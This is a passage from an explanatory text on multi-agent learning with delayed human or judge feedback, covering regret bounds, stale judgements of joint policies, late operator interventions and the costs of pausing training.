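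The theorem assumes a constant delay that the players know, a game whose state doesn't change, and players who all use the method. It also assumes that, after each delay, every player learns what each of its actions would have earned. A judge who marks one joint action as bad gives much less information than that.

The more recent *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the delay and lets it vary unpredictably in two-player zero-sum games. Ordinary optimistic methods keep each new policy close to the previous one, but late feedback may concern a much older policy. The paper's method therefore keeps the new policy close to several earlier ones, including those that the new feedback describes. If both players use it, each player's regret grows in proportion to the largest number of rounds awaiting feedback at once,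 plus one, which is the best possible dependence. The rewards must vary smoothly with the players' choices, and the players must know how sharply the rewards can change. The paper also extends the method to more players and to players with different delays.

A team can have low regret and still do poorly. When both agents in the original matching game toss coins, their expected regret is zero, but they earn only half of what they could.

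### Judgements of a joint policy that no longer exists

A judgement that was correct when made can do harm if it arrives late, even if it reaches the right agent. Suppose b chooses 0 with probability 0.6 in the matching game, and a judge who has been watching reports that a does well to choose 0. If b's learning lowers that probability by 0.02 per step, it will be 0.4 when her report arrives ten steps later. The report then makes a choose 0 more often, although 1 would now match more often. With a single agent in a fixed environment, a correct judgement of an action's immediate result would still be valid when it arrived.

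A judgement of one agent's behaviour goes stale if it depends on what the other agents were doing and they have since changed their behaviour. A record of the joint action and its result, such as "When agent a chose 0 and agent b chose 1, the team failed", remains true. Agents can therefore use old feedback if the system stores it with the full joint action and the state. But feedback on joint actions that the agents no longer choose may have little to do with their current mistakes.

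Late interventions can fail for the same reason. Suppose an operator sees agent a choose 0 and agent b choose 1, and orders a to switch. Before the order arrives, b may notice the mismatch and switch by itself. If b switches with probability 0.2 per step and then keeps its new choice, the probability that it has switched is 0.49 after three steps and 0.59 after four. The order creates a match only if b has not switched, so an order that arrives after three steps is slightly better than doing nothing, and one that arrives after four is worse.

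### Whether a pause solves the problem

If every agent stops learning until the judgement arrives, the judgement still describes the current joint policy. M3HF pauses training for comments. Yang and colleagues formalise the same idea with batches, in which the agents keep acting but do not change their policies.

The effect of late feedback depends on how often the team has to wait for it. Suppose a batch needs feedback on 100 episodes and each piece arrives 50 episodes late. The team must then play 150 episodes, a third of them only to wait. With 1,000 judged episodes per batch, waiting takes up about 5 per cent, but the agents go much longer between corrections. If the robots block a corridor once in every ten episodes, a wait of 50 episodes means about five more blockages. Stopping the robots during the wait would prevent these but would also stop the deliveries, whereas in a simulator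 a full stop would only lose time.

A pause works only if everyone who affects the result stops changing, but human teammates and another company's agents will keep adapting. The judgement can also become outdated during the update that follows the pause. If a and b both change in response to the same report, each changes the conditions under which the judge assessed the other. Updating one agent per pause avoids this, but a team of ten would need ten pauses, or 500 episodes of waiting in the example above.

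Pausing learning does not help with late commands either. A car approaching a junction keeps moving while the order to brake is on its way, whether or not its policy is frozen.
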